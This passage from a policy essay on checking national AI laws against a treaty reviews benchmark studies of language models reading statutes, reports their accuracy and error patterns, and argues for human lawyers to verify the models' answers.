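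Restrictions should depend only on key questions, because a country's score can fall without the country becoming more dangerous. For example, it could fall from 80% to 77.5% because the country's notification form lacks a box for electricity use.

### Can a language model do the first reading?

Asking 40 questions about each of 50 countries requires 2,000 answers, many drawn from long statutes in unfamiliar languages. Reviewers are already slow. In 2023, 72% of the European Commission's cases over unreported transposition exceeded its one-year target, according to EU auditors cited in *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* (Sartor and Dal Pont, 2025). Language models could speed up the first reading, and recent experiments give some idea of how well they would do it.

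The largest of these tests, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), compared laws across American states. It tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The reference answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year. Two of the tools were commercial products from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third was STARA, a research program that some of the same researchers had helped to develop. STARA splits a legal code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on, and asks a language model which provisions answer the question.

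| Tool | Answers correct | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the official survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool was only slightly more accurate than answering "yes" to everything, which would have been right half the time. It accepted only 300 characters of instructions, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Lexis+ AI was inconsistent, changing 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

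STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the official survey contradicted. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases and the government's lawyers had missed the provisions. STARA's corrected score of 92% reflects this finding, but it may still be too high, because the researchers rechecked answers where STARA disagreed with the survey. A provision that both STARA and the lawyers had missed would still count as a correct "no".

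STARA's real mistakes would also matter in a review of AI laws. STARA classified a Michigan provision on sharing information with a federal department as a power to deduct debts from benefits. A reviewer could similarly mistake an AI authority's right to receive data for a right to inspect. STARA also counted expired rules that remained in the code, and because it searched only statutes, it missed rules that some states keep in regulations.

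An accuracy of 92% is also less reassuring under a capped rating. If errors were independent, a tool with that accuracy would answer all six key questions correctly for only about 61% of laws. The other 39% would have at least one wrong answer and could get the wrong grade. A cap stops good answers from hiding a serious gap, but it also increases the effect of a single misreading on the grade. A lawyer should therefore check every answer the tool gives to a key question.

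Audrito, Spada and colleagues came closer to a real transposition check in *Towards semi-automating European legislative harmonisation analysis* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, parts of the EU's decision on the European Arrest Warrant and the matching national provisions of France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain. They asked it to find each European legal concept in the national text and classify the match as exact, partial or absent. A legal expert then checked 200 of its answers.

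The model identified the right national text in 99.5% of cases but classified the match correctly in only 75.5%. Nearly all the errors were matches it wrongly called partial. It was right only about a third of the time when it called a match partial, compared with about 97% when it called a match exact or found none. For instance, it treated "expenses incurred in the national territory" as a partial match for the "expenses of the executing member state", although the Portuguese drafters had only adapted the phrase to their own country.

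This kind of error is fairly safe in a first reader, because false alarms waste a lawyer's time but don't hide a faulty law. However, the model had an easier task than a treaty reviewer, because experts had already paired the articles and all the texts were in English. The expert who checked the answers had also written the list of concepts, which Audrito and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the scores. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need to be tested on whole legal systems in the original languages. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (2026) describes a prototype that suggests matching provisions in Japanese, Korean and French law, which could help reviewers find the provisions to compare.

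Judging whether anyone applies a law raises a different problem, because a review that counted every passage using the law's language would credit a country with enforcement that never took place. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether AI could detect when French courts were applying an article of law without citing it. Of the 66 false alarms from one combination of models, 37 came from passages that used the article's language although the court had not applied it, often because one of the parties had repeated the wording in its claim. Human annotators had also disagreed on 45 of the 66, so many of these cases were hard for people too.

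National regulators may find models useful for a related job, checking whether companies comply with the law. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether documents about fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.856 with those of legal experts, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well models can judge whether a law complies with a treaty.

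Sartor and Dal Pont conclude that existing tools for checking transposition give only limited support and still need testing in real conditions. They want the tools to cite the specific articles behind each conclusion and expert lawyers to check the output. They also point out that a few American and Chinese companies supply most of the leading models. In a review of AI laws, those companies might be subject to the statutes their models were used to check. The secretariat could use at least two models from companies in different countries and have a lawyer settle every disagreement between the models. Governments may also start drafting laws to suit the software, as some aviation authorities have written manuals to suit ICAO's questions. The secretariat should therefore test its tools on statutes that look complete but contain a hidden exemption.

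For the three invented laws, a model could probably fill in most of the score table and quote the clause behind each "yes". A "no" takes more work, because a lawyer has to check that the missing power isn't in another statute, a regulation or a court ruling. Human assessors would also have to decide whether unfamiliar wording achieves the same result as the treaty, whether an exempt laboratory could cross the threshold, and whether the country's courts would let an inspector enter. Sartor and Dal Pont would not let AI decide whether a legal system respects fundamental rights, which in this example would include whether the inspection powers go too far.
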